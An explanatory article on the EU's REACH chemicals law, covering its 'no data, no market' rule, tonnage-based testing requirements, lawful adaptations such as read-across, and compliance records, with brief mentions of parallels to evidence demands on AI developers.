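# REACH's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals, its compliance record, and what it implies for AI capability evidence

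## How the EU moved the duty to test chemicals from authorities to companies

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. Its formal name is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), and it entered into force on 1 June 2007. It requires a company to submit data on a chemical to a public agency before making or importing one tonne or more of it a year. Before REACH, public authorities had to investigate most of the chemicals on the European market themselves, and they completed very few of these investigations. The nearly twenty years of practice under REACH are relevant to artificial intelligence because lawmakers have begun to ask AI developers for similar evidence about dangerous capabilities.

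Article 5, *No data, no market* (2006), bars anyone from manufacturing a substance in the EU or placing it on the market without registration, "where this is required". The ban on manufacturing applies even when the whole output is exported. Registration is required only from one tonne a year for each manufacturer or importer, which leaves most laboratory research below the threshold. Polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, are exempt for now. Chemicals already on the market got staggered deadlines, the last of them in 2018.

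### Terms and division of roles

A substance is a chemical, such as benzene. A mixture is a blend of substances, such as paint, and an article is a finished object, such as a chair. Companies register only substances under REACH, but they may have to register a substance because it is part of a mixture or because an article is designed to release it, as a scented toy releases fragrance. The company that registers a substance is called the registrant, and its file on the substance's identity, uses and hazards is called the registration dossier.

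The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper (a policy plan that precedes a bill) that led to REACH, distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is a harmful property of the chemical itself, for example that it causes cancer, together with the dose at which it does so. Exposure is how much of the chemical reaches people or the environment, which depends on how people use it. Risk combines the two. A carcinogen has the same hazard in a sealed reactor as in a floor polish, but poses far more risk in the polish.

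The four parts of the law build on one another. Registration brings in the data, which authorities then examine during evaluation. Authorisation is a permit system for "substances of very high concern", including chemicals that cause cancer or genetic damage. Restriction is the power to ban or limit any substance that poses an unacceptable risk. The following division of work among companies, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), the member states and the Commission (the EU's executive) comes from the recitals of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, which give the reasons for the law, and a question-and-answer page at EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs.

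| | Companies | ECHA | Member states | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gather data, assess risks, submit the dossier | Checks that the dossier is complete, and rejects it if not | Inspect companies and set penalties | Can amend the technical annexes |
| Evaluation | Propose tests and supply more data on demand | Checks a share of the dossiers and decides on proposed tests | Examine suspect substances and vote on ECHA's draft decisions | Decides if the member states are not unanimous |
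| Authorisation | Apply for permission for a particular use | Gives an opinion | Propose most of the substances | Grants or refuses permission |
| Restriction | Obey the ban or limit | Gives an opinion | Propose most of the restrictions | Decides |

ECHA opened in Helsinki on the day REACH entered into force. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the European Chemicals Agency* (2007), it had a year to become fully operational. Member states kept responsibility for inspections and penalties. ECHA's role in enforcement is to host a forum where national enforcers coordinate. Its budget was €15 million for 2007 and was forecast to average €90 million a year over the next 15 years, most of it from company fees.

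### Existing and new chemicals after 1981

The EU's first chemicals law, a 1967 directive, dealt with labels. The six member states at the time had different rules for classifying, packaging and labelling dangerous substances, which hindered trade. In 1979 lawmakers added a duty to notify and test, which applied from September 1981. The European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 67/548/EEC* (1998), a review of the four main chemicals laws then in force, traces most of the later problems to that date. Chemicals on the market by 18 September 1981 went onto a closed inventory, EINECS (the European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances), which has 100,106 entries. The law called these "existing" substances and any that came later "new".

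A new substance needed more tests as its annual volume rose, with thresholds at 10 and 100 kilograms and at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At low volumes, companies had to test for acute effects. At higher volumes, they had to pay for more expensive studies of long-term exposure, reproduction and cancer. The package required at one tonne was called the "base set". A company could sell a new substance only after a national authority had accepted its dossier, and from 1993 the authorities also had to assess the risks.

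Existing substances were exempt from these requirements because the first sale triggered the duty to test, and they were already on the market. Lawmakers could have included them, as the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did (Farmer 2012, *Historical Legislation*). But the American law had not produced enough data on existing chemicals either, and around 2000 the United States had to launch its own programme to obtain test data on 2,800 high-volume chemicals.

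By 2001 companies had notified some 2,700 new substances, but existing substances still made up more than 99% of the volume on the market. Systematic testing found about 70% of the new substances dangerous in some respect, while the EU had officially classified only about 3,000 of the 100,106 existing ones as dangerous. These figures are not strictly comparable, because many chemicals on the inventory were no longer traded and companies had classified others themselves, but the gap is very wide. The Commission assumed in the White Paper that about the same share of existing substances as of new ones would need classification once tested.

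The Commission accepted that the divide also hindered innovation, because a new chemical, quite possibly a safer one, needed tests from 10 kilograms a year while its existing competitor needed none at any volume. The 1998 review noted that companies were also known to sell new substances without the required notification. One EU enforcement project looked at 1,400 substances in 178 companies and found that the companies could not tell whether around 30% of the substances were "new" or "existing".

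### How few chemicals the authorities assessed

The EU proposed a systematic review of existing chemicals in a 1977 action programme and suggested a priority list in a 1983 programme, but it didn't create such a list until a 1993 regulation. According to Farmer, early drafts of the regulation gave the Commission much more of the work, and the Commission changed them after criticism from industry and member states.

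Under the 1993 regulation, companies that made or imported more than 10 tonnes a year of an existing substance had to report to the Commission. Above 1,000 tonnes, they had to send whatever hazard data they could find but did not have to run new animal tests. Between 10 and 1,000 tonnes, they reported little beyond quantities and uses. The Commission and a committee of member states used these reports and national lists to pick priority substances. A member state, the "rapporteur", then carried out a full risk assessment of each one. Companies had twelve months to supply any data missing from the base set for a priority substance. If the rapporteur wanted more than the base set, the committee had to agree. After the assessment, the Commission could publish a recommendation on reducing the risk and propose a ban or limit under a separate directive.

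Four priority lists, published between 1994 and 2000, named 141 substances. The European Commission's 1998 review shows slow progress. Of the 110 substances listed by then, 38 had come up for discussion, 19 had a completed report, and four had gone through the whole process. A first draft took between 18 and 29 months on average from the publication of the list, and agreement on the report generally took another 9 to 25 months, though the pace had picked up during 1998. Of the 19 completed reports, 14 recommended measures to reduce risk.

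Later counts of completed assessments are higher but still small. Farmer's table of recommendations published up to 2004 lists 28 chemicals. EUbusiness' *REACH EU chemicals policy Q&A* gives a figure of about 70 final reports for roughly 140 priority substances. This figure is higher because a report could be final well before the Commission published anything on it. The assessments led to only a few restrictions, on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, two brominated flame retardants, and nonylphenol and its ethoxylates. About 30,000 existing substances were sold in quantities above a tonne a year, so even by the higher count, authorities had completed reports on less than 0.25% of them.

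### The argument for reversing the burden

The European Commission published its response in February 2001. Its main argument was that the old rules were circular. Authorities could demand further tests on an existing substance only after showing that it might present a serious risk, which they could almost never do without test results. Companies did have to complete the base set of tests for substances on a priority list, but the problem remained for long-term studies and for the tens of thousands of substances that were never listed.

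Companies also gained from delay, because they could keep selling a chemical until the authorities had made the case for restricting it. According to the Commission, companies had usually handed over data when it helped them avoid a restriction, and otherwise assessments tended to end in a request for more information. Authorities lacked information that companies had or could get. Officials often could not establish all the uses of a chemical they were assessing, and the old law did not require the industrial customers who used it to report.

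Liability law did not fill the gap, because an injured person must normally prove that the chemical caused the harm to win compensation. That is nearly impossible when the harm appears decades later and nobody has tested the chemical. The Commission cited asbestos, benzene and DDT as substances that regulators had controlled only after they caused damage.

All of this supports moving the work to companies, but it does not show that the burden of proof alone caused the delay. The 1998 review also attributed the delay to a lack of staff in the member states and the Commission, a lack of commitment from both governments and industry, and the amount of data that a full assessment required. Much larger public budgets might have sped up the old system, but they would probably not have been enough to assess 30,000 substances.

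The White Paper therefore proposed one system for old and new chemicals, with companies responsible for producing data and assessing risks. About 80% of the 30,000 substances would need only registration. Authorities would evaluate the roughly 5,000 substances above 100 tonnes, and some 1,400 of very high concern would need authorisation. If a producer stalled by holding back information, the central agency could close the assessment and recommend precautionary measures, up to a total ban. The recitals of the adopted law contain no such provision.

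### The bargain of 2001 to 2006

The Commission estimated that testing existing substances would cost €2.1 billion over eleven years. It allowed €85,000 per substance for the base set, a further €250,000 for the tests required at 100 tonnes and €325,000 for those required at 1,000 tonnes. The average per substance was only €70,000 because two thirds of the substances were sold in volumes of 1 to 10 tonnes and would need little more than test-tube work.

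Without estimating the total benefits, the Commission argued that even a small reduction in diseases such as allergies would repay the cost of testing. A German advisory council had estimated that allergies alone cost Europe €29 billion a year, so a fall of less than 1% in that cost would cover the yearly testing bill. But nobody knew how many allergies untested chemicals caused, so the comparison leaves open whether REACH would achieve even that reduction.

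Ladefoged (2003), in a briefing for the Institute for European Environmental Policy, described the old system as widely regarded as "far from sufficient", chiefly because of its weakness on existing chemicals. The dispute was over how much to require, and for which chemicals. The industry association CEFIC endorsed the aims of the White Paper but objected to the bureaucracy, according to the press notice *CEFIC supports objectives of the white paper*. It wanted a testing programme that began with the chemicals of greatest concern, according to edie's *Environmentalists and industry criticise new European chemicals White Paper*. Greenpeace International welcomed a single system for old and new chemicals, but expected the plan would still fail to protect health and the environment.

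Politicians split along similar lines. The European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001) reports that in October 2001 one of its committees called for phasing out any substance of very high concern unless its use was essential and no safer alternative existed. The full Parliament then declined to widen the scope of authorisation by much and asked for less bureaucracy for small firms. Pressure also came from abroad. *EU White Paper*, an issue paper in the archive of a US House committee, warned of a major impact on American chemical companies that exported to Europe or operated there.

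The European Commission presented its bill in October 2003, and Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, had to agree on a common text. The Council presidency's note *REACH* shows that the government then chairing the Council reopened the annexes on scope and information requirements, with the stated aim of better protection without loss of competitiveness. Parliament gave its first opinion in November 2005, the Council settled its position in June 2006, and the two institutions adopted the final text that December.

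REACH as adopted demanded less than the White Paper had proposed. The Commission had wanted toxicological and ecotoxicological data, meaning data on harm to people and to wildlife, for every substance from one tonne upwards. For substances between 1 and 10 tonnes, the recitals of the final law limit new data of this kind to "priority substances" and mention incentives for the rest. By the White Paper's count, that band held about 20,000 of the 30,000 substances. The Commission had also planned for authorities to evaluate the data on every substance above 100 tonnes. Under the adopted law, ECHA instead rules on the tests that companies propose and checks a percentage of registrations for compliance.

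Environmental groups could claim a gain in the rules on authorisation. The White Paper had postponed a decision on most chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living tissue. The final law includes them among the substances of very high concern and allows the authorities to add others case by case.

### What the reversal covers

In a press report on the White Paper, Laurence Frost quoted the demand that industry "show that a substance isn't hazardous before it can be marketed". REACH requires registrants to produce the data, use them to assess the risks, and recommend safety measures to their customers, but not to prove that the substance is harmless. A registrant may report that its substance causes cancer and keep selling it, unless a restriction or the authorisation rules prevent the sale.

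No authority approves a substance or certifies that it is safe at any stage of registration. ECHA checks that the registrant has filled in each required part of the dossier, then gives the registration a number. It assesses whether the studies are sound, and whether the reasons for any missing studies are valid, in a later compliance check that covers only some dossiers. Under the recitals, registered substances "should be allowed to circulate" on the internal market.

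For most chemicals, the burden of proof in the strict sense stayed with the authorities. A member state that wants a restriction must prepare a dossier that demonstrates the risk and justifies action across the EU. The company has to prove its case only under authorisation, where it must show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The Commission had expected authorisation to cover about one in twenty registered substances.

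Control of new chemicals even became looser in one respect. Before 2007 a company had to wait for an authority to accept its dossier, and above one tonne the authority made a general check for compliance with the law. The White Paper replaced that check with spot-checks and computer screening. The European Commission listed abolishing the general check for substances below 100 tonnes among the savings that would let REACH run without a net increase in public resources.

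## What each tonnage band requires

REACH sorts registrations into four tonnage bands by how much of a substance one registrant makes or imports in a year: 1–10 tonnes, 10–100 tonnes, 100–1,000 tonnes, and 1,000 tonnes or more. Annexes VII, VIII, IX and X to the law list the data required for each band, in that order. The lists are cumulative, according to HSENI, Northern Ireland's safety regulator, so a company in the second band has to cover Annexes VII and VIII, and a company in the top band has to cover all four.

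Each annex has two columns. The first lists the standard study for each endpoint (a hazard property, such as skin sensitisation or toxicity to the unborn). The second lists when a company may omit or replace that study (an "adaptation") and when it must do more.

Suppose a company invents a solid organic compound for use in floor polish. It makes 5 tonnes in the first year, and output later grows to 50, 500 and then 5,000 tonnes a year. The table lists the main studies that become due at each stage. The costs are the White Paper's estimates for whole packages of tests. They predate the final annexes, so they indicate only the scale.

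| Yearly output | Health studies newly due | Environmental studies newly due | Vertebrate animals | Estimated cost (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | Skin and eye irritation, skin sensitisation, gene mutation in bacteria, acute toxicity by mouth | Short-term toxicity to water fleas, growth of algae, ready biodegradability | For acute toxicity; for sensitisation only if non-animal methods fail | Included in the next row |
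| 50 tonnes | Acute toxicity by a second route, one or two tests for genetic damage in mammalian cells, 28-day repeated dosing, screening for reproductive effects | Short-term toxicity to fish, breakdown in water, binding to soil | One species, both sexes, for the 28-day study; preferably rats for the screening; fish | €85,000 for a package close to Annexes VII and VIII combined |
| 500 tonnes | 90-day repeated dosing, effects on the unborn in one species | Long-term toxicity to water fleas and fish, breakdown products, build-up in living tissue, toxicity to soil organisms | Rodents for the 90-day study; rats or rabbits for effects on the unborn; fish | A further €250,000 |
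| 5,000 tonnes | Effects on the unborn in a second species, extended study of reproduction | Long-term toxicity to soil and sediment organisms, if the safety assessment points to a need | Rats or rabbits, whichever the company did not use before; one species for the reproduction study | A further €325,000 |

### From one tonne: Annex VII

At 5 tonnes the company has to report basic physical and chemical properties, such as water solubility, and run a short list of health and environmental tests. Most of the health tests use cells, bacteria or chemical reactions instead of animals. For skin sensitisation, the consolidated text of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires data on three steps that lead to an allergy: whether the substance binds to skin proteins, whether it inflames cells in the outer skin, and whether it activates the immune cells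 that start the reaction. If tests of one or two steps give a clear answer, the company can skip the rest. It may test on mice only if the other methods do not work for the substance or give no clear answer. According to *Understanding Annexes VII-X*, a guide from Labcorp, which sells such tests, acute toxicity is the only endpoint in Annex VII that needs vertebrate testing.

A bad result can trigger studies from higher bands. If the compound causes mutations in bacteria and this raises concern, the company must test it on mammalian cells, a study otherwise required from 10 tonnes. It must then propose a live-animal study from Annex IX, which normally applies from 100 tonnes. *Annex VI Information Requirements Referred to in Article 10* (2015) warns registrants more generally that the rules may require some tests earlier than the standard list does.

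Annex VII requires no studies of repeated exposure or effects on reproduction. A floor polish ingredient registered at 5 tonnes a year could therefore pass every required test even if a month of daily contact with it harmed the liver.

Many existing chemicals at 1–10 tonnes have even fewer requirements than this. In this band, new substances need the full Annex VII data, but a chemical already on the EU market before REACH (a "phase-in substance") needs it only if it meets one of the criteria in Annex III. One criterion covers substances that are likely, based on computer predictions or other evidence, to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, or to persist in the environment and build up in living tissue. The other covers substances that have a likely hazard of any kind and are widely used, especially in consumer products. If neither applies, the company needs to supply only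 the physical and chemical data (reachonline.eu's *Annex VII*, an unofficial copy of the law) and any relevant hazard data it already has.

This arrangement dates from the negotiations over the bill, when a note from the presidency of the Council of the European Union proposed requiring new data in the lowest band only for substances that met simple criteria for concern. Because fewer substances would then need testing, the presidency thought it could add more tests, and proposed ones for acute toxicity, biodegradation and toxicity to algae. All three are in Annex VII today. Companies with a suspect substance therefore pay for more data than the lowest band would otherwise have required, while other companies in the band pay for almost nothing.

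The relief's weakness is that a company applies the criteria before testing the substance. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) guides registrants through the process using the example of a solid organic substance made at less than 10 tonnes a year, and describes scenarios that require the full data set. But a chemical that nobody has studied, with a structure that prediction models handle poorly, may show no sign of danger and so qualify for relief.

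### From ten tonnes: Annex VIII and the chemical safety report

At 50 tonnes, the company has to study repeated exposure for the first time. Laboratory staff give the compound to males and females of one species for 28 days and look for damage. The company also has to run a separate screening study, preferably in rats, for effects on fertility and offspring. It has to test acute toxicity by a second route, through the skin or the lungs, depending on how people are likely to encounter the compound, and short-term toxicity in fish.

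From this tonnage band up, the company must also write a chemical safety report. It uses the test results to estimate a level of exposure at which it expects no harm. If the substance is hazardous, the company also describes the conditions of each use and estimates the resulting exposure, such as how much polish vapour a cleaner breathes in during a shift. It compares the two figures and, if exposure is too high, recommends measures such as ventilation or gloves. The company sends these descriptions, called exposure scenarios, to its industrial customers. A customer that uses the substance outside the conditions described generally has to write its own report unless it uses less than one tonne a year.

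The safety report can also lead to more tests. If the assessment leaves doubt about how the substance affects aquatic life, for example, the company must propose a long-term study that would otherwise be required only at 100 tonnes. Below 10 tonnes, no one has to compare hazard with exposure, even though industrial workers and consumers may be using the substance. REACH obliges the Commission to review whether the report should also cover smaller volumes, but the threshold is still 10 tonnes.

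### From 100 and 1,000 tonnes: Annexes IX and X

At 500 tonnes the studies become longer. A 90-day rodent study follows the 28-day one, because some substances build up in the body or do damage that a month of dosing does not reveal. In a prenatal study, laboratory staff dose pregnant rats or rabbits and examine the foetuses. If the results raise concern, the company must propose a second study in the other species. The fish study now covers early life stages or the growth of young fish. The company also has to identify what the substance breaks down into, and find out whether it builds up in living tissue and harms soil organisms.

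The most demanding health study is the extended one-generation reproductive toxicity study, in which a laboratory doses parent animals and follows their offspring. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, it is required only if earlier studies show harm to reproductive organs or give other grounds for concern. From 1,000 tonnes, it is required in any case, unless an adaptation applies. Under the current wording, set out in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/477* (2022), particular concerns may also require the laboratory to breed a second generation of offspring or examine effects on the developing nervous and immune systems.

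At 999 tonnes, the polish ingredient might never undergo this study if the shorter ones raised no concerns. At 1,000 tonnes, the company would have to propose it, along with the prenatal study in a second species. Tests for genetic damage in live animals, however, are required only after a positive result in cells or bacteria, even in the top band.

### Proposals before tests

A company with gaps in its Annex VII or VIII data generally fills them by running the tests. For studies in Annexes IX and X, it must first send ECHA a testing proposal. For the top band, *Annex X* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2007) also requires a time schedule. Testing proposals are mainly meant to prevent needless animal experiments, since REACH allows new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort.

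If a proposed test involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes the name of the substance and the endpoint on its website. Anyone with valid data on the question then has 45 days to submit it. ECHA considers these submissions and drafts a decision, on which the member states also have a say. ECHA can accept the test, change its conditions, require additional tests or reject the proposal. If several registrants have proposed the same test, they have 90 days to agree on who will carry it out for all of them and to tell ECHA. Otherwise, ECHA picks one of them.

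ECHA has 180 days to draft its decision on a testing proposal for a new substance. For existing substances, it had until 1 December 2012 if the proposal arrived by 1 December 2010, and until 1 June 2022 if it arrived by 1 June 2018. The company can sell the substance while it waits for the decision and while the study is under way. "No data, no market" therefore holds only for the lower two annexes, because a company can enter the market after only proposing the expensive studies of long-term exposure and reproduction.

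A company that starts directly at 500 tonnes may, until its test results come in, have less data on repeated exposure than one that sells 50. Under the present wording, it can omit the 28-day study if it has proposed the 90-day one, and the reproductive screening if it has proposed one of the fuller studies. This spares animals, since the longer study makes the shorter one redundant. An ECHA factsheet on testing sets out the options for registrants at 100 tonnes and above who lack the 28-day study and the screening, and the minimum their dossiers need to pass ECHA's completeness check.

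### Why volume sets the requirements

The recitals of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* justify the bands on the grounds that the more of a substance a company makes or imports, the more of it is likely to reach people and the environment. This is plausible as a rough rule, and lawmakers had little other information about chemicals whose uses nobody had recorded.

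Volume is also cheap to establish. A company knows its output from production and import records, and an inspector can look at the same records. Hazard is much harder to use as a trigger, because one would need test results to decide which tests are due. The old system for existing chemicals had failed on that circle, and a volume threshold avoids it. (Lawmakers later chose another easily counted quantity, the computation used in training, as a trigger for some duties on AI developers.)

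A third reason is proportionality. The Commission estimated in 2001 that the full programme of tests would cost €660,000 per substance. Spread over one year's output, this is €132 per tonne for a company that makes 5,000 tonnes, but it would be €132,000 per tonne for one that makes 5. At that price, many chemicals sold in small amounts would disappear from the market, including some that are safer than their competitors. Even with the bands, smaller producers pay more per tonne. The €85,000 package costs €1,700 per tonne for a company that makes 50 tonnes.

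The bands lighten the requirements for substances made or imported in small quantities, whatever the size of the firm. Supporters' description of them as protection for small firms is therefore only partly right. A small importer may bring in 200 tonnes of one cheap solvent and face heavier requirements than a multinational that makes 5 tonnes of a specialised dye.

### Objections to volume, and the replies

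Volume does not measure how harmful a substance is. A chemical that causes cancer at tiny doses needs no registration at 900 kilograms a year, while a nearly harmless one needs the full programme at 1,000 tonnes unless it qualifies for adaptations. Volume is also a poor guide to exposure when uses differ. Workers may never touch 5,000 tonnes circulating in a closed plant, whereas most of the 5 tonnes in a spray polish ends up in people's homes.

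REACH corrects for this in several ways. Under the Annex III criteria, the lowest band's requirements depend partly on suspected hazard and consumer use, and worrying results can trigger studies from higher bands. ECHA gives priority to testing proposals for substances that may persist in the environment or cause allergies, cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. The deadlines for existing chemicals also took account of hazard. Companies that made or imported one tonne or more of a known carcinogen, mutagen or substance toxic to reproduction had to register it by the end of November 2010, the same deadline as for substances at 1,000 tonnes or more. Most other substances at 1–100 tonnes had until the end of May 2018.

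These corrections work well for substances already under suspicion. The early deadline applied to chemicals that someone had tested and found dangerous, so an untested carcinogen at 5 tonnes fell under the latest deadline. The extra tests in the annexes also depend on an earlier result, and the lowest band produces few results that could indicate long-term harm. At low volumes, REACH seems able to speed up the study of a known problem but not good at finding an unknown one.

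Another objection is that the bands apply to each manufacturer or importer, not to the market as a whole. If twenty companies each import 9 tonnes of the polish ingredient, 180 tonnes enter the EU, yet none has to supply a 28-day study or a safety report. A single company importing the same 180 tonnes would have to cover Annexes VII and VIII and propose the studies in Annex IX, even though people who breathe in the polish are no safer when the imports are split.

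REACH partly addresses this through substance evaluation, in which a member state examines a suspect chemical in depth and may demand data beyond Annexes VII to X. ECHA must consider the combined tonnage of all registrants when it sets priorities for these evaluations. But an evaluation requires grounds for considering that the substance poses a risk, and an authority must find the staff to carry it out. For chemicals that many firms supply in small amounts, REACH therefore relies on authorities to identify a possible risk and investigate it, which is the method it was meant to replace.

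Fixed thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. By the 2001 estimates, a company that goes from 99 to 100 tonnes needs another €250,000 of tests. If the substance sells for €10 per kilogram, the extra tonne brings in €10,000. The incentive is weaker because companies that register the same substance can share the cost of studies, and a company with growing sales will usually prefer to grow. But when a product's volume hovers around a threshold, staying below it is more profitable.

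Indirect evidence suggests that ECHA takes this seriously. According to APA Engineering, a firm that sells compliance services, registrants who move to a lower band after receiving a draft decision from ECHA must now prove how much they made or imported in the last year. The rule makes it harder to escape a demand for missing studies by claiming a smaller volume. It does not affect companies that actually keep their volumes low, or show how many there are. More, narrower tonnage bands would weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold but complicate the system. A trigger based on total market volume would make each company depend on sales figures that its competitors keep secret.

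### Changes since 2020

The Commission has revised the annexes twice in recent years but has not changed the tonnage thresholds. Both revisions followed a 2019 action plan in which the Commission and ECHA concluded that some of the requirements were unclear.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021), which applied from January 2022, requires companies to run animal studies at "appropriately high dose levels" and to justify any limit that the properties of the substance impose. Many test methods leave the choice of dose to the company, and a study at low doses can miss a harmful effect. The regulation also lets a company omit the 28-day study once it has proposed the 90-day one. The older wording in reachonline.eu's *Toxicological Information* allowed this only if a longer study was already available.

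The 2022 revision, which applied from October of that year, spelled out what follows from a positive test for genetic damage and which animal species companies should prefer for testing. It also removed a fish test for animal welfare reasons. The European Commission described the changes mainly as clarifications of how ECHA already evaluated dossiers, though it accepted that some companies would have to update theirs.

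Neither revision broadly increased the data required at low volumes. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission had called for enough data to identify every carcinogen made in or imported into the EU, whatever the volume. Labcorp told its customers to expect further requirements as a result. Adding them would have meant a wider reform of REACH, and work on that reform stopped in April 2026.

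## Lawful ways to omit a standard study

A company can comply with REACH without many of the standard studies in Annexes VII to X. Lawmakers wanted to minimise animal testing, and they recognised that some tests are physically impossible and others would add nothing to existing knowledge.

Article 25 allows vertebrate tests only as a last resort, a rule that Humane World for Animals (2026), an animal-protection group, treats as central to the law. Under the text in REACH Online's *Article 13*, companies must produce information on human toxicity "whenever possible" without vertebrate tests, for example with cell cultures, computer models or data on related substances. ECHA tells registrants that they must consider such alternatives and use them where they can. A missing animal study is therefore not in itself a sign of a breach, and running one may be a breach if a valid alternative could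 have replaced it.

Besides the exceptions for single endpoints in column 2 of each annex, Annex XI contains general rules for adapting any of the standard studies.

### Exceptions for a single endpoint

The exceptions in column 2 mostly cover cases where the answer is already clear. Under the wording the European Commission adopted in 2021, a company can omit the 90-day study if a reliable 28-day study has shown severe damage and allows an estimate of the dose that would be harmless over 90 days. It can also omit the study if it has, or proposes, a reliable study of longer exposure in a suitable species.

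The exceptions for reproductive studies follow the same logic. A company can omit these studies for a substance known to cause heritable genetic damage if it already has appropriate safety measures. Omitting them on the grounds that a substance is harmless is much harder. The company needs a comprehensive set of tests that found no toxicity, proof that the body doesn't absorb the substance, and evidence that people have no significant exposure to it.

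Companies have sometimes interpreted these exceptions too broadly. Many omitted long-term tests on fish and water fleas, apparently thinking short-term results were enough for their safety assessment. In 2020 the Board of Appeal, which hears companies' challenges to ECHA's decisions, ruled that the long-term studies are a standard requirement from 100 tonnes, whatever the safety assessment concludes. Companies could also omit studies of build-up in living tissue solely because a substance dissolved poorly in fat. In 2021 the Commission ended this for substances such as detergents, which can accumulate in other ways.

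### The general rules of Annex XI

Annex XI offers seven routes. The table combines the text in REACH Online's *Annex XI* with the Commission's changes of 2021.

| Route | What the company relies on | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | An older study that did not follow today's methods, or records of people exposed to the substance | The study measured the same key effects over at least as long a period; human data had proper comparison groups and long enough follow-up |
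| Weight of evidence | Several independent sources, none sufficient alone | Together they support a conclusion on the question that the standard study would have answered |
| Computer prediction (QSAR) | A model that estimates hazard from chemical structure | The model is scientifically valid and suits this type of substance |
| In vitro methods | Tests on cells or tissue outside a living animal | The method is suitable; if the result is negative, formal validation of the method is also necessary, or else the standard test |
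| Read-across | Data on one or more similar substances | The structural similarity makes the hazard predictable, and the source data are as thorough as the standard study |
| Technical impossibility | No test result | A property of the substance prevents the test, for example because it ignites in water |
| Exposure-based waiving | An assessment of how much of the substance reaches people and the environment | Exposure is absent or insignificant and always well below a safe level, or strict containment applies throughout |

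The company must document its reasons for using any of the seven. HSE's *General rules for adaptation given in UK REACH Annex 11*, the British regulator's guidance on the UK version of these rules, adds that each adaptation must address the particular information requirement. A general statement that the substance is safe is not enough.

Since the 2021 changes, the "existing data" route has covered only studies from before 1 June 2008, so a company can't run a cheaper, non-standard test today and submit it as existing data.

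Computer models and cell tests work best for simple endpoints. George Cartlidge of ECHA told a workshop that neither could yet fully replace the animal study for more demanding endpoints, such as repeated-dose toxicity (Cartlidge (2025), in *Grouping and read-across (human health)*). For those endpoints, they can only support another argument. For example, a test on liver cells can reveal damage to those cells, but it can't rule out harm to the kidneys or the nervous system after three months of exposure.

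A company can cite limited exposure to omit only the repeated-dose and reproductive studies required from 10 tonnes a year and the studies in Annexes IX and X. Unless it relies on strict containment, it must derive a safe exposure level from the tests it has, allow for the extra uncertainty, and show that exposure stays well below that level. Deriving the level is difficult without data on the effect in question. A substance permanently sealed inside an article can also qualify, provided none escapes during the article's life and the company handles it under strict controls during production and waste treatment.

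For the 90-day study of an ordinary consumer chemical, this often leaves weight of evidence and read-across, of which read-across is by far the more common.

### Two justifications for omitting a 90-day study

Suppose the floor polish ingredient from the previous section has reached 500 tonnes a year, so a 90-day study is due. The ingredient is an ester, a type of compound that the body can split into an acid and an alcohol. The company has no 90-day study of it but finds one on a similar ester, in which rats showed no harm. It could use that study to make a weak or a strong argument for omitting its own.

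In the weak version, the company writes that both substances are esters of similar size, so they will have similar effects. It attaches a summary of the rat study but gives no details of the other ester's impurities. It has no evidence on how quickly the body breaks down either substance, and its only animal data on the polish ingredient come from a single-dose test.

The strong version explains why the prediction should hold. The company argues that the body rapidly splits both esters into the same acid, which accounts for any toxic effect, and supports each step:

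- It gives the composition of both substances, including impurities.
- Measurements in blood show that both esters break down quickly and completely.
- The two esters release different alcohols, so it supplies toxicity data on the one from the polish ingredient.
- Both substances have a 28-day study, and the results agree on which organs are affected and at what dose.
- The 90-day study on the other ester followed the standard method and used high enough doses.

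Both versions pass the completeness check because each dossier has a source study and a written justification in the required fields, so the company can sell the polish ingredient either way. Only a compliance check would show which read-across is weak. ECHA would then reject it and ask for the missing data.

In such a check, ECHA's assessors would use the agency's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)*, which divides an argument into elements and grades the confidence each deserves. A substance can't serve as a source if the company hasn't provided its identity and impurities. ECHA wrote the framework for its own staff, but it has also influenced how companies structure their arguments, according to *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, a comparison of guidance on the method. In a ruling reported in ECHA's *Board of Appeal's latest decision emphasises the importance of fully justifying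 read-across*, the Board backed the demand that registrants explain how and why similar structures result in similar properties.

A weak read-across argument can stand in for a study for years. In December 2014, the Italian manufacturer Polynt registered a substance made by reacting an acid compound with the alcohol nonanol, at 1,000 tonnes or more a year, and used read-across in place of the 90-day study (*Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency*, 2021). ECHA rejected the read-across in December 2017 and gave Polynt until 3 January 2019 to supply the information. On that day Polynt submitted a revised read-across, which ECHA also found inadequate. In May 2019 Polynt reported that it had stopped making the substance, saying a fire had ended its supply of a raw material. When ECHA formally declared the dossier non-compliant in June 2020, the registration was five and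 a half years old and still had no 90-day study.

### How often companies use each route

ECHA reports to the Commission every three years on alternatives to animal testing. The table compares figures from its 2023 report, *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation*, with figures from its June 2026 report. The 2026 figures come from a summary by the consultancy CIRS, *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives* (2026). The percentages are averages across all endpoints and all registered substances in the analysis.

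| How the company met the requirement | To July 2022 | To July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental study | 30.9% | 31.9% |
| Read-across | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Outright omission (waiver) | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Weight of evidence | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Computer prediction | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| All four adaptations | 36.8% | 36.7% |

In most of the remaining cases, the law requires no information. (The 2023 report's total of 32.7% for adaptations excludes weight of evidence.) These figures count in vitro tests as experimental studies, so the share of animal tests is lower than the figure in the first row. Between 2022 and 2025, 89.4% of new studies on skin irritation and corrosion were in vitro.

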